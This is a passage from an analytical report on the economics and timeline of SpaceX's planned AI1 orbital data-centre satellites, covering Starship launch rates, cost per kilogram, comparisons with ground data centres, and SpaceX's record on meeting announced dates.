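| Environmentally cleared at the three sites | 145 |
| 3,000 Starlink V3 satellites | −50 |
| 1,000 Starlink V2 Mobile satellites | −20 |
| Two Moon landings, each with 16 refuelling flights | −34 |
| Other customers | −5 |
| Left for AI1 | 36 |

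Thirty-six flights carrying 100 tonnes each would add AI1 satellites with a total peak power of about 250 MW. With 65 tonnes per flight, the satellites' total average power would be about 130 MW. SpaceX could give AI1 a larger share of flights by delaying Starlink, but that would be a considerable gamble, because AI1 is an unproven business and Starlink brought in more than half of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

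### Musk's forecast of daily launches

*Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots* (Gerut, 2026) reports that on SpaceX's 4 August earnings call, Musk forecast daily Starship flights by about August 2027. He also said on the call that Flight 14 was tentatively due at the end of August and would include an attempt to catch the Ship, if regulators agreed. SpaceX launched it four weeks late and brought the Ship down in the Pacific. That delay, on a forecast made less than a month ahead, is a reason for caution about one that requires a huge increase in flight rate within a year.

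If Flight 16 launches on time, SpaceX will have flown Starship five times in 2026. That would only equal its previous record for a year (IT之家, *SpaceX计划将得州星舰发射频次提升至每年456次，正接受美国政府审查*, 2026). One flight a day would be 73 times that rate.

The gaps between flights are shrinking quickly, from 66 days to 46 and then to a planned 33, each about 30% shorter than the one before. This is the best argument for Musk's forecast. If the trend continued, SpaceX would reach a flight a day in March 2027, well ahead of his forecast. But three gaps make a very short trend, and for the later flights SpaceX would have to build a rocket every few days or reuse stages much faster than it ever has.

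Falcon 9 has a longer record than Starship. SpaceX launched 61 times in 2022, 98 in 2023, 139 in 2024 and 165 in 2025, according to the investor Tunguz. The fastest annual growth was 61%, in 2023. Starting from five flights in 2026, Starship would need about nine years at that rate to reach one flight a day. If its flights doubled every year, it would pass 143 a year in about five years and reach one a day in a little over six.

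Starship could well grow faster than that. SpaceX designed it for reuse from the start, has several pads under construction and already knows how to run a busy launch business. The company ended June with $100 billion in cash and investments. Rapid growth is also easier from a small number of flights, so Starship might fly ten times as often in 2027 as in 2026, or about once a week. Even that remarkable increase would bring it to only a seventh of the rate Musk predicted.

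Even if the rocket is ready, the number of approved launches limits how often it can fly. Launching once a day from 1 January would use up all 145 approved launches by late May. Under the present limits, SpaceX could launch daily for a few weeks, but not for a full year without the larger Starbase allowance or the Louisiana site.

Dinner reports that Musk has also predicted more than 30 launches a day by 2030. That would require all 15 planned pads to launch twice a day within about a year of the first possible launch from Louisiana.

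## What a kilogram to orbit must cost

SpaceX probably has to launch AI1 for about $200 per kilogram or less for the satellite to compete with data centres on the ground. At $200, launch would cost about $2,900 per kilowatt of peak power, close to what SpaceX has spent per kilowatt to build its newest data centre. SpaceX would also have to make the satellite's panels, radiators and frame for a few hundred dollars per kilogram, which may be harder than reducing the launch cost.

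Cost here means what SpaceX spends, which is far below the price it charges customers. In *SpaceX Initiation Report*, written for the financial data company PitchBook, Granda (2026) estimated that a Falcon 9 launch in 2027 will cost SpaceX $17 million and sell for $74 million. SpaceX can launch AI1 at cost, while a rival would have to pay SpaceX's price to launch its own AI satellites.

That advantage is smaller while flights are scarce, because SpaceX can't sell a flight it fills with AI1 satellites. Granda expects a Starship launch to sell for about $100 million in 2027. If customers are waiting at that price, using a flight for AI1 costs SpaceX $100 million in lost revenue, or $1,000 per kilogram with a 100-tonne payload.

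### Adding up the cost of a launch

Each flight uses up part of the value of both stages, and SpaceX also has to pay for repairs, propellant and ground operations:

cost per kilogram = (booster build cost ÷ booster flights + Ship build cost ÷ Ship flights + repair + propellant + ground operations) ÷ payload

SpaceX has not published what a Starship costs to build. A rough figure comes from the paper on Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan for satellites that carry Google's own AI chips. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) estimates that launching on Starship V4 without reuse would cost about $460 per kilogram. At 200 tonnes per launch, that is $92 million, nearly all of it for the rocket.

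The examples below assume that a V3 costs $90 million to build, with $55 million for Super Heavy and its 33 engines and $35 million for the Ship and its heat shield. V3 is smaller than V4, but SpaceX still builds it in small numbers.

Most of the other inputs are based on Falcon 9. Granda estimates that SpaceX spends $2.5 million recovering and refurbishing a booster that costs $31 million to build, or about 8%, and the examples use that rate for both Starship stages. They also include $5 million for ground operations, slightly more than Granda's figure for Falcon 9, and $1.5 million for propellant, based on the Suncatcher estimate for V4. The last column uses more optimistic figures of 1% of the build cost for repairs, as in the Suncatcher paper, and $2 million for ground operations.

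| Cost per launch, $ million | Nothing reused | Booster flies 20 times, Ship once | Both fly 20 times | Both fly 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Heavy | 55.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Ship | 35.0 | 35.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Repair | – | 4.4 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Propellant | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ground operations | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 96.5 | 48.7 | 18.2 | 5.3 |
| **Per kg with 100 tonnes** | $970 | $490 | $180 | $53 |
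| **Per kg with 65 tonnes** | $1,480 | $750 | $280 | $82 |

The 65-tonne row uses the rough payload estimate for AI1's sun-synchronous orbit. At that payload, SpaceX would have to launch for $13 million to reach $200 per kilogram, compared with $20 million if Starship could carry its full 100 tonnes.

Reusing only the booster halves the cost, but the lost Ship then accounts for more than 70% of what remains. Falcon 9 also loses its upper stage on each launch, and a new one accounts for $10 million of the roughly $19 million that Granda estimates a launch cost in 2025. At that year's average load of 13 tonnes, Falcon 9 cost SpaceX about $1,500 per kilogram.

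An expendable Starship could carry more than the table assumes. With 190 tonnes on board and both stages lost, a launch would cost about $510 per kilogram. Flights 14 and 15 used new rockets but carried only an estimated 49.4 tonnes of satellites each, so on these inputs they cost nearly $2,000 per kilogram, more than Falcon 9.

Once each stage flies 20 times, further flights save little. Even if both stages lasted forever, the cost in the third column would fall only from $180 to about $140 per kilogram, because SpaceX would still pay for repairs, propellant and ground crews on every flight. Reducing it further to $53 depends mainly on cheap repairs and a much leaner launch operation. If SpaceX lost a stage in one of every 20 catch attempts, each stage would fly at most 20 times on average.

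Granda estimates $407 per kilogram for early reuse in 2027, $173 for proven reuse in 2040, and $67 in an undated "moonshot" case. These figures assume a payload of 150 tonnes. With V3's 100 tonnes, the same launches would cost $610, $260 and $100 per kilogram.

The Suncatcher paper's estimates are more optimistic, at less than $15 per kilogram if SpaceX reuses every part 100 times, or $38 if repairs take 15% of the vehicle's cost. The paper assumes a larger payload, which explains much of the difference from the table. Propellant alone would cost about $8 per kilogram of payload on V4 and $15 on V3, so neither rocket's launch cost could fall below that without cheaper propellant.

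None of these figures includes the cost of developing Starship, on which SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion (The Next Web, *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*). Spreading $15 billion over the 14,300 tonnes in the first gigawatt (GW) of AI1 satellites would add about $1,050 per kilogram, while spreading it over a million tonnes would add $15 per kilogram.

SpaceX can't recover that money by cancelling AI1, so it shouldn't affect the decision to launch. The planned $100 billion site in Louisiana should, because SpaceX has yet to spend most of its cost. If the site lasted 20 years and launched 100 tonnes a day, it would add $137 to the cost of each kilogram. At a million tonnes a year, it would add only $5, so very cheap launches require a very large amount of cargo.

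### What SpaceX has promised

In June, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set a goal of cutting the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from the "historical average launch cost". The company cites a NASA estimate of $18,500 per kilogram for that average, so the target is about $185 per kilogram or less.

The baseline makes a large difference:

| Baseline | Cost per kg | After a 99% cut |
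|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | $54,500 | $545 |
| NASA's historical average | $18,500 | $185 |
| Falcon 9, as SpaceX quotes NASA | $2,700 | $27 |

The Shuttle figure comes from Cambridge Judge Business School (2026). Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* repeated the 99% projection in August without giving a baseline. A reader who applied the cut to Falcon 9 would expect launches at $27 per kilogram, but propellant alone would cost about $15 per kilogram on V3.

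On the August earnings call, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that Starship aims to reduce launch costs tenfold compared with Falcon 9. If he meant cost per kilogram, a tenfold cut would give $270 from the $2,700 baseline, or $150 from the estimated $1,500 that Falcon 9 cost SpaceX in 2025. Both are close to the $185 target, so the two goals are consistent even though the percentages sound very different.

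Neither the prospectus nor Johnsen's statement gave a date. Scientific American reported that SpaceX would need a 99% reduction to land a crew on the Moon by September 2028, a date that appears in leaked documents. That requirement seems too strict, since SpaceX could land astronauts at a loss. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks satellites and launches, told the magazine that SpaceX would probably make Starship work, but more slowly than some of its fans expect.

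At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that space would be the lowest-cost place for AI within two or three years, according to The Next Web. Five months later, SpaceX told investors only that it could "eventually" achieve a lower cost than data centres on the ground.

### From kilograms to kilowatts

AI1's specific power of 70 kW per ton means that each kilowatt of peak power weighs 14.3 kg:

launch cost per kW = cost per kilogram × 14.3

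Dividing the result by the satellite's lifetime gives a yearly cost, which is easier to compare with an electricity bill.

| Launch cost per kg | Per kW | Per kW each year, 3-year life | 5-year life | 10-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,600, Falcon 9's price to customers | $51,400 | $17,100 | $10,300 | $5,100 |
| $1,500, Falcon 9's estimated cost in 2025 | $21,400 | $7,100 | $4,300 | $2,100 |
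| $500, Starship with only the booster reused | $7,100 | $2,400 | $1,400 | $710 |
| $200 | $2,900 | $950 | $570 | $290 |
| $100 | $1,400 | $480 | $290 | $140 |

These figures rise by a quarter if based on AI1's average power, and they double if the satellite turns out twice as heavy. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates a launch cost of about $1,600 per GPU at SpaceX's long-term target for Starship, compared with $74,000 on Falcon 9. It assumes 16 tonnes for 1,000 GPUs, which implies about $100 per kilogram. AI1 weighs almost twice as much per GPU, about 30 kg, so launching it at the same rate would cost nearly $3,000 per GPU.

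Launch costs are unlikely to stop SpaceX from putting up a first gigawatt. Launching the 14,300 tonnes would cost about $7 billion at $490 per kilogram, with every Ship thrown away. SpaceX could afford that from its $100 billion in cash and investments, though it may be a poor way to spend the money.

### What computing costs on the ground

A data centre on the ground needs a building, power equipment, cooling and electricity. Estimates of these costs vary enormously, and so does the amount SpaceX could save by going to orbit.

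SpaceX builds data centres unusually cheaply. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two clusters of Colossus II, SpaceX's newest AI data centre, at $2.7 million per megawatt, or $2,700 per kW. SpaceX removed the figure from later versions. Morningstar judged the cost to be about a quarter of the industry benchmark, which would put the benchmark at roughly $10,800 per kW.

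*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) gives a much higher figure. It puts a 1 GW data centre at $35 billion to $60 billion, of which computers account for only $12 billion to $20 billion. Electrical equipment, cooling, land and construction make up most of the rest, at $26,000 to $40,000 per kW.

The total is plausible, but the computers' share of it is probably too low. Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX deliberately builds more power and cooling than its GPUs need, because GPUs are much more expensive. In the second quarter, SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI computing and added 0.4 GW of capacity, which works out to about $40,000 per kW. This ratio is rough because some of the money will have paid for later capacity. Subtracting $2,700 per kW for construction leaves about $37,000 per kW for the chips and the rest of the computer.

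Data centres in orbit and on the ground both need those chips. Spread over five years, the chips cost about $7,400 per kW per year, 13 times as much as launching them at $200 per kilogram. Orbit can therefore save money only on the other costs, which are the smaller part of the total.

Van Berkel puts electricity at $600 million a year for 1 GW, or $600 per kW. The Suncatcher paper gives a range of $570 to $3,000 for US data centres, depending on local prices and how much power goes on cooling. If a building and its equipment last 15 years, an assumption chosen here for illustration, the ground costs that SpaceX could avoid in orbit are:

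- about $780 per kW a year for a data centre as cheap as Colossus II,
- about $1,320 at the industry benchmark,
- about $3,720 at the benchmark with the most expensive electricity.

Launching AI1 at $200 per kilogram costs $570 per kW a year when spread over five years, which is less than any of the three. But SpaceX also has to build the satellite. Apart from the half-tonne computer, AI1 has about 1.64 tonnes of panels, radiators and other equipment, or 10.9 kg per kW. The table gives the most SpaceX could spend on each kilogram of that equipment and still match the cost on the ground over five years.

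| Launch cost per kg | Matching Colossus II | Matching the benchmark | Matching the benchmark with the most expensive electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $200 | $100 | $340 | $1,440 |
| $100 | $230 | $470 | $1,570 |
| $0 | $360 | $600 | $1,700 |

At $340 per kilogram, SpaceX would have about $560,000 to spend on everything in the satellite except its computer. This target is between the price of a new car, perhaps $20 to $30 per kilogram, and that of an airliner, more than $1,000. SpaceX expects to build satellites "at the scale of automotive manufacturing". If it does, it may reach the target, but an early AI1, built in small numbers, will almost certainly cost far more.

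These calculations leave out interest, which would add more to the cost of orbit than to the cost of running on the ground. An operator on the ground buys electricity month by month, while SpaceX has to pay for panels and launches to supply five years of power before the satellite starts work. The calculations also leave out staff and maintenance, because satellites need operators and ground stations too.

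### Why the break-even studies disagree

The most quoted break-even figure is $200 per kilogram, from the Suncatcher paper. The paper compares the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of electricity on the ground, using the Starlink V2 Mini as its example. That satellite weighs 575 kg and its panels produce an estimated 28 kW, which works out to about 20.5 kg per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, the launch cost spread over five years is $810 per kilowatt per year, which is within the range of electricity costs on the ground.

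The paper leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and Google's researchers stress that it isn't a full study of whether the idea makes economic sense. At $200 per kilogram, launch therefore stops being the obvious obstacle, but that price isn't enough on its own to make orbit cheaper.

The $200 per kilogram figure is also a price rather than a cost, since Google would have to buy its launches. The researchers assume that prices will continue to fall by about 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. For the price to fall from Falcon Heavy's $1,800 per kilogram to $200 by around 2035, SpaceX would need to launch another 370,000 tonnes. That is about 1,800 launches at 200 tonnes each, or 3,700 V3 launches at 100 tonnes each.

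SpaceX's prices have not followed that curve. It starts at 400 tonnes launched, and SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes by March 2026. That should have brought the price down to about $700 per kilogram, but the paper gives Falcon 9's current price as $3,600. SpaceX has had too little competition to need to pass its savings on to customers, and that could be true of Starship as well. Granda forecasts a Starship price of $420 per kilogram in 2040, which is more than twice the Suncatcher target and five years after the target date.

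Van Berkel also uses $200 per kilogram but compares the cost of launch with that of an entire data centre. Launching 1 GW would cost $2 billion, which is small next to the data centre's $35 billion to $60 billion. The $2 billion assumes 10 kg per kW, SpaceX's long-term target. At AI1's mass per kW, launch would cost $2.9 billion and take 143 V3 flights. Van Berkel mentions 50 launches, which would require both the lighter satellites and 200 tonnes on each rocket. Like the Suncatcher paper, this comparison omits the cost of building the satellites.

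*Orbital Data Centers* (2026) includes it, and its result is much less favourable to orbit. The condition is simple:

launch cost per kg + satellite build cost per kg ≤ ground cost per kW ÷ satellite mass per kW

For a satellite of about 1 megawatt that weighs 40 kg per kW, launch and construction together must cost less than $250 per kilogram if the ground alternative costs $10,000 per kW. The limit rises to $1,000 per kilogram if the ground alternative costs $40,000 per kW. Every extra $1,000 per kW spent on communications and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

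Most of the disagreement comes from the satellite's mass. At AI1's 14.3 kg per kW, the limits rise from $250 and $1,000 to $700 and $2,800. If SpaceX launched for $200 per kilogram, that would leave $500 to $2,600 per kilogram to build the satellite.

The higher figure leaves less for launch than it appears to. A ground data centre's cost of $40,000 per kW usually includes the chips, in which case the satellite's build cost must include them too. At $37,000 per kW, the computer alone would take up about $2,600 of the $2,800.

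| | Satellite mass per kW | Satellite's build cost | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suncatcher | 20.5 kg | Left out | Electricity | Similar at $200 per kg |
| Van Berkel | 10 kg | Left out | A whole data centre | Launch is a small part at $200 per kg |
| *Orbital Data Centers* | 40 kg | Included | $10,000–40,000 per kW | Launch and construction must total less than $250–1,000 per kg |

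A satellite's lifetime matters almost as much, because launch and hardware cost two-thirds more per year if it lasts three years instead of five. Musk said in August that AI software is improving so quickly that even Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, might one day do work comparable to a human engineer's. If old chips stay that useful, SpaceX could keep its satellites running for as long as the hardware survives. But chips that fall far behind newer ones may still not bring in enough revenue to pay for replacements.

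Starcloud, a start-up that also wants to put data centres in orbit, makes much the same case as SpaceX. According to van Berkel, Starcloud's white paper lists cheap solar power, lower cooling costs and almost unlimited room to grow as the benefits. These savings on electricity and buildings depend on the same launch and satellite costs as AI1.

*Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a paper that the European Space Agency helped to fund, reaches the most cautious conclusion, that data centres in space are technically feasible today but do not yet compete on cost. It also calls for a full comparison that includes ownership costs and revenue. Without one, the $200 threshold is best treated as a rough guide.

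### SpaceX's best case

The strongest argument for AI1 is more about time than cheap electricity. New data centres in the United States and Europe can wait five to eight years for a grid connection, according to Space Insider. Chips currently generate a lot of revenue, but only once they have power.

Musk guessed in August that Nvidia's Rubin chips would bring in $30 to $50 per watt. He didn't say over what period, but a year would fit SpaceX's claim that its new computing pays for itself in under a year. If he meant per year, a kilowatt of chips that starts running a year earlier would earn $30,000 to $50,000 more. That would cover launching the hardware for that kilowatt, even at Falcon 9's $1,500 per kilogram.

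This only works if SpaceX is short of power, which it currently isn't. It brought the first Colossus II cluster online in 91 days. Musk expects SpaceX to have about 15 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, more than it will have chips for. He named memory chips as the current limit on AI, and satellites need them as much as data centres on the ground do.

Power could become the limit later. Adding 100 GW of computing a year on the ground would mean raising US electricity generation by about a fifth of its present level every year. No country has added generation to such a large grid at anything close to that rate, and local opposition to data centres could slow construction further. Computing in orbit would then have to beat the price of electricity that is very difficult to obtain, rather than today's price.

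SpaceX would also have lower costs than anyone else trying this, because it would launch at cost, make its own satellites and use Starlink to carry the data. It also plans to install the satellite's computer in data centres on the ground, because Musk expects the simpler design to be cheaper than an ordinary rack. Producing the computer for both uses should reduce its cost, but the saving would apply equally on the ground, so it wouldn't narrow the cost gap between orbit and the ground.

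### If launches were free

Cutting the launch price from $200 per kilogram to zero would save $2,900 per kW, or about 7% of what SpaceX now spends on a kilowatt of computing on the ground. At 100 GW a year, launches at $200 per kilogram would cost $286 billion annually, and the computers would cost $3.7 trillion at today's prices. SpaceX cannot pay either sum now, and cheaper rockets would not reduce the cost of the computers.

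Failed chips could easily cost more than the launch, because nobody can replace them in orbit. If an average of 10% of a satellite's chips were not working over its life, SpaceX would lose the use of $3,700 worth of chips per kW, more than the cost of launching them at $200 per kilogram. The company plans to run its computers extensively on Earth first, which should catch many early failures. The Suncatcher paper suggests carrying spares, but those cost money even if launching them is free.

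A rocket failure could destroy 46 AI1 satellites carrying about $255 million worth of computers, nearly three times the assumed cost of the rocket. SpaceX doesn't usually insure its launches, so each 1% chance of losing the cargo adds about $26 per kilogram to the expected cost. That would raise the $53 per kilogram in the most optimistic example by about half.

Even if launches were free, a group of satellites would not work like one large data centre. On the ground, operators connect thousands of racks so that any half can exchange data with the other half at full speed. Van Berkel compares such a network with 8,000 satellites joined by lasers to their nearest neighbours. The two halves of the group could exchange only about 400 links' worth of data at once if the satellites formed a cube, and about 90 if they formed a flat layer, compared with at least 4,000 on the ground.

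Training a large AI model involves constant such exchanges, so expensive chips would sit idle waiting for data. Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models in orbit is unlikely to compete, but that running finished models there may be feasible. Running a model suits AI1 much better, because each satellite has 72 GPUs and can answer many requests by itself.

The greatest benefit of very cheap launches might be a cheaper satellite. Granda expects Starship's size to encourage "lazy engineering", in which builders choose heavier, ordinary industrial parts over expensive miniature ones. If mass mattered less, SpaceX could perhaps meet its cost target by using thicker radiators, more shielding and spare pumps.

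But heavier satellites would need more flights, and even free launches would still need government permission.

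## What "by the end of 2027" means

SpaceX and the press have attached the end of 2027 to several events, from the first test of an AI computer in orbit to a launch rate of 1 gigawatt (GW) a year. A first test by then looks possible. The launch rate would require launching hundreds of satellites in a single month, all built in a factory that SpaceX expects to start up at about the same time. SpaceX could reach that rate years late even if the first satellite works perfectly.

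| Event | Date | Who gave the date | The least that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prototype satellites | Early 2027 | Press reports | Two test satellites in orbit |
| Demonstration of AI computing in orbit | Late 2027 | Two people who heard SpaceX executives | One working satellite |
| First Starmind launches | 2027 | Musk and Johnsen | One satellite in orbit |
| Gigasat in production | Late 2027 | SpaceX and Musk | A working production line |
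| Launches at a rate of 1 GW a year | End of 2027 | Musk | About 556 satellites in one month |
| 5 to 10 GW of computing on the ground | End of 2027 | Musk and Johnsen | No satellites at all |

### The Reuters report

On 9 June 2026, the day after Musk presented AI1, Akash Sriram of Reuters reported that SpaceX was aiming to launch its first demonstrations of AI computing in space by late 2027. Sriram's sources were two people who had attended investor presentations before the share sale. Both attended a meeting at Goldman Sachs, and one also attended a second meeting. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, took part in both meetings.

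The two attendees said the executives described the first satellites as demonstrators, meant to prove the technology before any wider commercial service. The Reuters report gives no number of satellites or launch rate for 2027, and it doesn't say that the demonstrators would be full-size AI1 satellites.

SpaceX's prospectus gave a later date for the start of deployment, "as early as 2028". One attendee, an investor, thought this left managers room for delays to Starship or to satellite production, but Reuters reported no formal condition on the 2027 date. The two dates are compatible because the prospectus did not separate demonstrations from commercial satellites.

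Michael Monaghan, a portfolio manager at Founder ETFs who wasn't at the meetings, told Reuters that orbital data centres are a difficult but bounded problem, which made him more confident in the schedule. This is a good argument for a first satellite, since engineers know roughly what it has to do and can test most of its parts on the ground. It is much weaker for a launch rate, which also depends on a new factory, a new rocket and several regulators.

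Musk and Johnsen have both repeated the 2027 date since SpaceX sold its shares, so the date was not only meant to promote the sale. Gizmodo's *Report Says SpaceX Plans to Launch Space Data Center Test* sensibly advised readers in June to bear the timing in mind, because SpaceX was then about to sell the shares.

### Prototypes in early 2027

Some articles give an earlier date. Billionaires.Africa (2026) wrote on 9 June that two prototype AI satellites were due to launch in early 2027, ahead of a full commercial constellation. Notebookcheck also put the launch of the first AI1 prototypes in early 2027.

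SpaceX's *Starmind* page and Musk's June presentation don't mention such a launch. The date also doesn't fit well with what the executives told investors, because with two prototypes due in early 2027, SpaceX would have little reason to promise its first demonstration for late 2027.

The claim may come from confusion with Google's Project Suncatcher. Google announced in 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites with the satellite company Planet by early 2027, which matches the number and date in the claim. This is only a guess, but without a statement from SpaceX, the early-2027 date is best ignored.

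### Gigasat and the 1 GW rate

Musk's forecast of "some reasonable volume" from Gigasat by the end of 2027 is slightly bolder than SpaceX's website, which says the factory will produce thousands of AI satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". Tesla North's *SpaceX Just Unveiled Its First AI Satellite* says only that production will begin by the end of that year.

A start in 2027 is feasible. Tom's Hardware called it credible because making solar arrays, wiring and satellite bodies is mostly conventional work. As of June 2026, SpaceX had not broken ground on the satellite building, which left about 18 months until the end of 2027. Tesla, Musk's car company, went from breaking ground in Shanghai to delivering its first cars there in under a year.

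Gigasat could start production long before it makes the 128 satellites a week needed for 1 GW a year. Suppose it started in October 2027 at five satellites a week. It would reach 128 a week around December 2028 if output doubled every three months, which would be very fast, or in early 2030 if output doubled every six months.

In the Singju Post's transcript, Musk calls his target of an annualized rate of 1 GW "our best guess" and "not a promise of what we'll do". To sustain that rate for one month, SpaceX would have to launch about 83 megawatts, or 556 satellites at their peak rating of 150 kW. That would take 12 Starship flights with 46 satellites each, or 19 with a more realistic 30. SpaceX's shortest planned gap between two Starship flights so far is 33 days.

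Three full loads in a single week would be enough to reach a rate of 1 GW a year. An announcement in December 2027 that SpaceX had reached that rate would therefore mean little unless the company also said how long it had kept it up.

This figure is easy to confuse with the 5 to 10 GW of computing that Musk forecast for the same date on SpaceX's 4 August earnings call, up from just over 2 GW at the end of 2026. Nearly all of that computing would be on the ground. Even if SpaceX launched at the 1 GW rate for the whole of December 2027, the satellites would add less than 2% as much computing as it hopes to build on the ground that year.

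### From August to December 2026

On the August call, Musk said of the Starmind satellites that "we expect to start launching these next year". Outlook Business described this as bringing the date forward from 2028 and pointed to a larger deployment in 2028. Techstrong.it put the first launches in the fourth quarter of 2027.

Musk's public target of "by the end of 2027" was nearly the same as the "late 2027" that Shotwell and Johnsen had reportedly given investors before the share sale. It looked like an acceleration only when compared with the prospectus.

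A small start in late 2027 and a larger deployment in 2028 is a sensible plan, but it is hard to reconcile with 1 GW a year by December 2027. To reach that rate in time, SpaceX would have to launch hundreds of satellites within weeks of the first one, before learning much about how it performed.

Johnsen kept to the same date at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, saying SpaceX aimed to launch its first Starmind satellites in 2027, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). He also gave a target of 5 to 10 GW for ground-based data centres by 2027, with further growth in 2028 as the orbital plans develop.

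SpaceX's third-quarter results followed in October. *Starlink Growth Slows as AI Takes the Lead at SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reported that the AI business, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence", had overtaken Starlink. All of that business runs on the ground. Its growth gives SpaceX more money to spend on AI1, but also means a year's delay to the satellites would do the company little harm.

When Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy on 1 December 2026, it said the computer would fly with SpaceX in 2027. This is useful support for the date because Nvidia has to supply the hardware, but it describes only a first flight. To fly by the end of 2027, the computer has at most 13 months from the announcement to get through production, vibration tests and vacuum tests, and to be fitted into a satellite.

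### The satellite licence

The FCC removed one obstacle on 25 November 2026, when its order DA 26-1273 licensed up to one million satellites in orbits between about 500 and 1,002 km. That range includes the orbit of about 600 km that SpaceX plans for AI1. SpaceX had applied for the license in January, as Griessel notes.

SpaceX may launch up to a million satellites but doesn't have to launch that many. The order sets a deadline for the first satellite, which SpaceX could meet by launching a single demonstrator. It also includes a debris condition at 600 km.

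Dead satellites stay in orbit longer at higher altitudes, where there is less air to drag them down. AI1 has an unusually large area for its mass, so a dead one tumbling at 600 km would probably fall within a few years. At 1,000 km, the same satellite could stay up for many decades. If 1% of a million satellites failed there, SpaceX would leave 10,000 large objects that nobody could steer.

The letters "DA" show that FCC staff issued the order under authority delegated by the commissioners. Opponents have 30 days to ask the commissioners to review it, so a challenge was still possible in early December.

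The licence also does not cover the launches, which need FAA approval. At 46 satellites per flight, a million AI1 satellites would take about 21,700 launches, or 150 years at the present limit of 145 a year.

### What has to happen first

A rate of 1 GW a year depends on five steps, roughly in this order:

1. SpaceX needs a satellite that is ready to fly.
2. Its chips have to work in orbit.
3. Gigasat has to turn out satellites in large numbers.
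4. Starship has to deliver cargo routinely.
5. Enough flights have to be free for AI1.

A demonstration needs only the first two steps and one successful launch.

AI1's design is still changing. Musk called the June version a draft, raised its power in July, and now has to fit a new computer into it. The parts it shares with Starlink V3 are further along. Shotwell said in August that SpaceX had connected every satellite through every laser link during Flight 13, although that flight lasted only about an hour. The radiator is less certain. Griessel quotes Musk as saying in March that SpaceX obviously knows how to get rid of heat in space, with 10,000 satellites in orbit, but AI1 would produce several times as much heat as any of those and would have to pump coolant for years without a leak.

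The chips face radiation as well as heat. A charged particle can flip a bit in memory or permanently damage a circuit. Google has tested its own AI chips under radiation on the ground but still wants to fly two prototypes before building anything larger. SpaceX should learn some things from its first satellite within weeks, such as how often errors occur and how hot the chips run, but it will take years to find out whether the computer lasts five years.

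Supply is no problem for a demonstrator with 72 GPUs, but a gigawatt of satellites would need about 480,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware puts Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest data centre on the ground, at 555,000. In June Musk still planned versions of AI1 for other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's, but in August he said SpaceX would build exclusively on Nvidia. That gives the engineers one computer to work on, but a shortage at Nvidia would delay both the satellites and the ground data centres.

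The first satellite doesn't need Gigasat, because SpaceX could build a few by hand at one of its existing sites. It doesn't need its own Starship either, because one or two AI1 satellites could launch from Texas with a load of Starlinks. They would be in a less suitable orbit, with up to about 35 minutes of darkness in every 97, but SpaceX could switch the chips off in the dark and still test almost everything. Even a Falcon 9 could lift the mass of one AI1 satellite, but the satellite would have to fold small enough to fit inside the rocket's nose.

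The last two steps are much harder to complete by the end of 2027. SpaceX has put cargo into orbit on only two Starship flights, both with new rockets. It also has other urgent uses for the flights it expects to make in 2027. In August, Shotwell listed SpaceX's near-term goals as reaching orbit, catching and reusing both stages, and deploying Starlink V3. She also wants Starship to launch new mobile phone satellites before late 2027, when SpaceX is due to start using radio spectrum it is acquiring from EchoStar. AI1 is supposed to fly at the same time.

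SpaceX could do well at all of this and still fall far short of 1 GW a year. Suppose the first AI1 reaches orbit in December 2027 and works, and Starship flies once a week throughout 2028, about ten times as often as in 2026. If a quarter of those flights carried full loads of AI1, SpaceX would launch about 600 satellites in 2028, with a total peak power of 90 MW. That is less than a tenth of the annual rate Musk hoped to reach by the end of 2027.

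### SpaceX's record on dates

Starship has usually been late, sometimes by many years. Sriram describes it as years behind Musk's original targets.

| Target | When Musk gave it | Target date | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cargo on Mars | September 2017 | 2022 | Not done |
| Reach orbit | September 2019 | Within six months | 28 September 2026 |
| Fly often with real payloads | 2025 | 2026 | Two flights, 52 satellites in orbit |
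| Full reuse | June 2026 | Later in 2026 | No V3 stage has flown twice |
| Launch Flight 14 | August 2026 | End of August | 28 September 2026 |
| Catch a V3 Ship | August 2026 | 2026 | 14 November 2026 |
| Catch a V3 booster | August 2026 | 2026 | Not done |

The Mars date was for an earlier design of the rocket, and Musk called it aspirational. The orbit date, which he gave on 28 September 2019, is a fairer test. Starship reached orbit exactly seven years later. That slightly overstates the delay, because in March 2024 an earlier Starship came very close to orbital speed, and SpaceX stopped short of orbit on purpose. Even so, Musk had forecast six months, and it took at least four and a half years.

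Musk's dates for regular service have also slipped. Asianet Newsable (2025) quotes his prediction that Starship would be "flying frequently with real payloads next year", meaning 2026. Starship delivered real payloads only twice in 2026.

Forecasts for the next few months have been much more accurate. Flight 14 flew only four weeks after the date that *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)* (2026) reported on 4 August. On an earnings call that same day, Musk said SpaceX would try to catch both stages in 2026. SpaceX caught a Ship on Flight 15, and it will have one more chance to catch a booster this year if Flight 16 flies in December.

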